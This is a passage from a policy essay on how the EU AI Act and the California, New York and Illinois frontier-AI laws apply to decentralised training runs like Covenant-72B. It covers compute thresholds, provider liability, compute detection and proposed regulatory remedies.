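Dividing a run among many participants doesn't reduce its compute for legal purposes. When a provider makes a model by averaging several sets of weights, the computation behind all of them counts, and DiLoCo averages the participants' work in every round. It is less clear whether rejected updates count. In an average round of Covenant-72B, 7.5 of the 24.4 submitted updates were rejected. When a provider generates private synthetic data and keeps only the best of it, the guidelines also count the computation behind the discarded data, and the same reasoning might apply to updates. If Covenant-72B's published token count covers only accepted work, including rejected updates would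 raise the total by 44%, more than the 30% margin of error the Commission allows.

### Who owes what for Covenant-72B

At about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, Covenant-72B passes only the lowest threshold:

| Law | Compute threshold | Covenant-72B's compute | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | 4.8 times the threshold | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5% of the threshold | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
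| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | 0.5% of the threshold | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | 0.5% of the threshold | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | 0.5% of the threshold | January 2027; some duties from January 2028 |

Under EU law, the provider is most likely Covenant AI, which designed and coordinated the run and published the model under its own name. The Apache licence gives users the freedoms that the exemption requires, so the company probably has to produce only the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The summary has to be public, so anyone can check whether it exists. The Bittensor tokens that Covenant AI earned from the project probably don't affect the exemption, because the test is whether users have to pay for the model, and they don't. Leaving Bittensor did not end the company's duties. The European Commission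 can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Opentensor Foundation is probably not the provider. Its payment formula helped fund the run, but the foundation did not commission or release this model. Under the guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository is still the provider. By similar reasoning, a foundation that only maintains the blockchain would not be the provider.

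Validators had real influence over the model because they chose which updates entered it, but they worked within Covenant AI's system and didn't publish the result. Contributors did most of the training, but they developed the model for someone else, so under the rule on joint projects the coordinator would normally bear the duties.

A contributor could become a provider later by modifying the model. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. For Covenant-72B, that is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or training on another 370 billion tokens. Someone who used far less compute to remove the model's safeguards would normally have no obligations under these rules.

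There are at least three situations in which the texts give no clear answer:

- A participant might upload a half-trained copy before the organisers release anything. That would be the first time anyone had made the model available in the EU, but the participant would have done only a small part of the training.
- A network might have no coordinator that the law recognises. Psyche calls its smart contract the coordinator, but a program is not a person or a body, so the Commission would presumably look to Nous Research. If a network really had no organiser, it would have to decide whether the participants together formed an "other body", a phrase in the Act's definition that the guidelines don't explain.
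- The coordinator might dissolve after the release. Providers have to keep their documentation up to date for as long as the model is in use, and nothing in the guidelines names a successor.

A protocol model would face stricter rules than Covenant-72B if it passed the same threshold. It couldn't use the open-source exemption, because its weights are secret and customers have to pay for access. Somebody would therefore have to provide the full documentation, and because the network is designed to have no owner, its participants would have to decide who.

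### The state laws and a larger run

The American laws don't apply to Covenant-72B, but they might apply to a run about 210 times as large. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law archived by AGORA (unrelated to Pluralis's Agora), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold and has "used, or intend[ed] to use" the necessary computing power. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same definition.

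A company like Covenant AI would clearly have started the training, but it could argue that it hadn't used the computing power, which belonged to the contributors. If each contributor counted separately and 17 did equal shares of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, each would have used about 6 × 10²⁴, and nobody would be a frontier developer. A court would probably reject this argument, since companies that rent cloud computers also use other people's hardware. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids the problem because its test is only whether the training used that much computing power, no matter whose it was.

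New York and Illinois also define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so a whole network could count as one developer. California's list of definitions doesn't include "person". It is debatable whether strangers who are paid to run the same software are acting in concert. Even if they are, the definitions don't specify which of them must file a report or pay a fine. In New York, penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

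The heaviest duties in all three laws apply only to a "large" frontier developer, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. The Illinois framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

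The revenue test suits companies better than networks. Affiliates are people or companies under common control, so independent contributors' revenue wouldn't be added to the coordinator's, and a start-up could coordinate a very large run without being a large developer. The definitions also leave unclear whether newly issued tokens count as revenue, and whose revenue to add up if the developer is a group.

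A smaller developer still has to publish basic information when it deploys a frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But under these laws, sharing a model mainly to develop it doesn't count as deployment. The organisers of a network like Covenant-72B's could therefore probably give every participant a full copy of the model before the organisers had to publish this information. The exception makes sense for a company working with a few contractors, but less so for a network where anyone with suitable hardware can join and keep the weights.

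Service providers mostly fall outside these laws. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine interprets New York's act as excluding companies that only use, deploy, license or host models developed by others. On that reading, a company like Cloudflare would not become a frontier developer just by storing a network's updates. The same reading would probably exclude people who joined a protocol model's network after training and only helped to run it.

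### Why oversight depends on large sites

A legal duty is of limited use if authorities don't know a training run is taking place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives three reasons why governments focus on computing power. Large runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips, and the amount of arithmetic used in training gives a rough measure of a model's capability. Data and algorithms are much harder to track, since people can copy them with almost no effort.

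The largest training runs are much easier to find because they use far more electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of these runs at well above 100 megawatts. BLOOM, which needed slightly more computation than Covenant-72B, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is hundreds of times less. A decentralised network would also divide that demand among many sites.

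Cloud companies' billing records include more detail than electricity meters provide, such as the type of chip and the hours of use. In tests on cooperative customers, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Accuracy falls when a training run is split across several cloud companies, and nobody has systematically tested such software against people trying to fool it. For now, regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain rely on developers to report their own compute.

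### What slow connections change

**Detection.** Low-communication training makes it more practical to divide one run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough to report it. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. The whole run still counts under EU law, so the legal duty remains, but a violation is harder to notice. Companies could look for customers whose machines regularly exchange data with machines elsewhere. They would need to share information with one another to do this, and infrequent exchanges are harder to recognise.

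Secret runs and open networks pose different problems. A permissionless network has to advertise to attract strangers, and Covenant-72B's participants also published their storage locations on a blockchain, so a run like that is easy to find. It is hard to decide whom to hold responsible and to enforce the law against people in many countries.

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and some policy researchers want cloud companies to do the same for anyone renting large amounts of computing power. In a decentralised network, though, each company sees only its own customers, and someone renting a single eight-processor machine doesn't look like the developer of a leading model. The checks would also miss participants who use their own machines, because they aren't renting from a cloud company.

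A US executive order from 2023, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, shows how easily a network can fall outside such rules. Its reporting rules covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The roughly 135 processors in a typical Covenant-72B round had a combined rated speed of about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, less than 1/300 of the first threshold. The stated download speed of 500 megabits per second was 1/200 of the second. More participants could eventually raise the combined processing speed above the threshold, but low-communication training removes the need for connections that fast.

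US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. One proposal would also limit each chip's connections outside an approved group to less than one gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second. This would disrupt conventional training in a large data centre, but might hardly affect methods designed for slow links. The limit is 16 times the download speed that Covenant AI stated, and Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions using 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

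A treaty limiting AI training would need ways to confirm that each country was complying. Inspectors can already visit data centres, and governments can monitor electricity use and trade in chips, but these methods work best when there are few sites to check. Scattered training would make it more useful to have chips that count their own operations, since these could in principle be monitored anywhere. Nobody has built a working prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become widespread.

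Existing chips would also lack the counters, and someone would have to combine the readings from thousands of owners without counting the same work twice. Countries that import chips might refuse to give a foreign authority information about how the chips are used, let alone the power to switch them off.

### How much oversight survives

Mueller, the most sceptical writer cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governing AI compute would require total control over distributed computing, which is unrealistic. This argument is persuasive if the aim is to know about every training run, but much less so if the aim is to oversee the largest ones.

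Low-communication methods reduce the data that machines exchange, but not the amount of arithmetic. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days needs about 29,000 of them. Anyone collecting that many has to buy or rent them from somebody. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect computing power to keep determining which companies and countries lead, and export controls to remain relevant.

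Current networks also have organisations that a government can approach. Covenant-72B had a company that ran the project, a storage host and a foundation that controlled the blockchain's payment rules. A court with jurisdiction could issue orders to any of them. This is a good argument against the claim that decentralised training is already beyond the law, but it will weaken if builders manage to replace these organisations with software.

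Epoch AI draws the more limited conclusion that rules that depend on finding large data centres can't reliably cover models small enough for decentralised networks to train. That seems about right. If the networks' training compute grew 20-fold a year, as it did earlier, it would go from the amount used for Covenant-72B to the EU's threshold for systemic risk in about a year.

Even without networks, a fixed compute threshold also gradually lets more capable models through, because better algorithms allow developers to reach the same capability with less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one writer, Alexander, who already considers the EU's systemic-risk threshold obsolete because developers can now produce open models with strong reasoning skills using a fraction of the computation earlier models needed. California's Department of Technology must recommend any necessary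 changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under the law, so the review would be a good opportunity to address networks.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is for cloud companies to report large amounts of computing. They could add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. They would have to pool these records to detect a divided run, which would reveal commercially sensitive information to competitors or the state and could expose researchers who have done nothing wrong. Reporting would also miss privately owned machines, and customers could move to countries without such rules. It would therefore be much more useful against large runs on rented chips than against a network of people using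 their own.

Kryś and colleagues also suggest that export controls pay more attention to memory speed and to the connections inside a machine. This is more promising than limiting long-distance connections. Covenant-72B's participants could use slow links to one another, but each had to hold a very large model on eight processors that exchanged data constantly. Fast memory is also expensive and makes up nearly half the cost of some advanced chips.

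Such controls would be less effective against split models, since Pluralis-8B ran partly on consumer graphics cards. Stricter limits might also affect scientists who use the same chips for climate or medical research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic study finding that overly strict export controls can backfire by encouraging a rival country to develop its own chips sooner.

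Lawmakers could also clarify who is responsible. They could follow the Commission's guidelines and name the coordinator, defined as whoever sets the training recipe or releases the model. This would cover all the larger networks so far and spare contributors who have no say in either decision, but it would give organisers a reason to hide their role or hand it to a program. Making every contributor liable would remove that incentive, but it would also drive away people who only wanted to lend a graphics card.

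The last proposal assumes that some capable models will spread whatever governments do. Kryś and colleagues support calls for more research on societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand misuse of AI, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities before attackers find them. Unlike the other remedies, resilience doesn't depend on finding a training run or its developer, and it helps equally against models from networks, published weights and stolen copies. The main objection is that defences take time and money, and some harms may be much easier to cause than to prevent. Resilience also wouldn't settle who should pay when a model with no clear provider causes damage.
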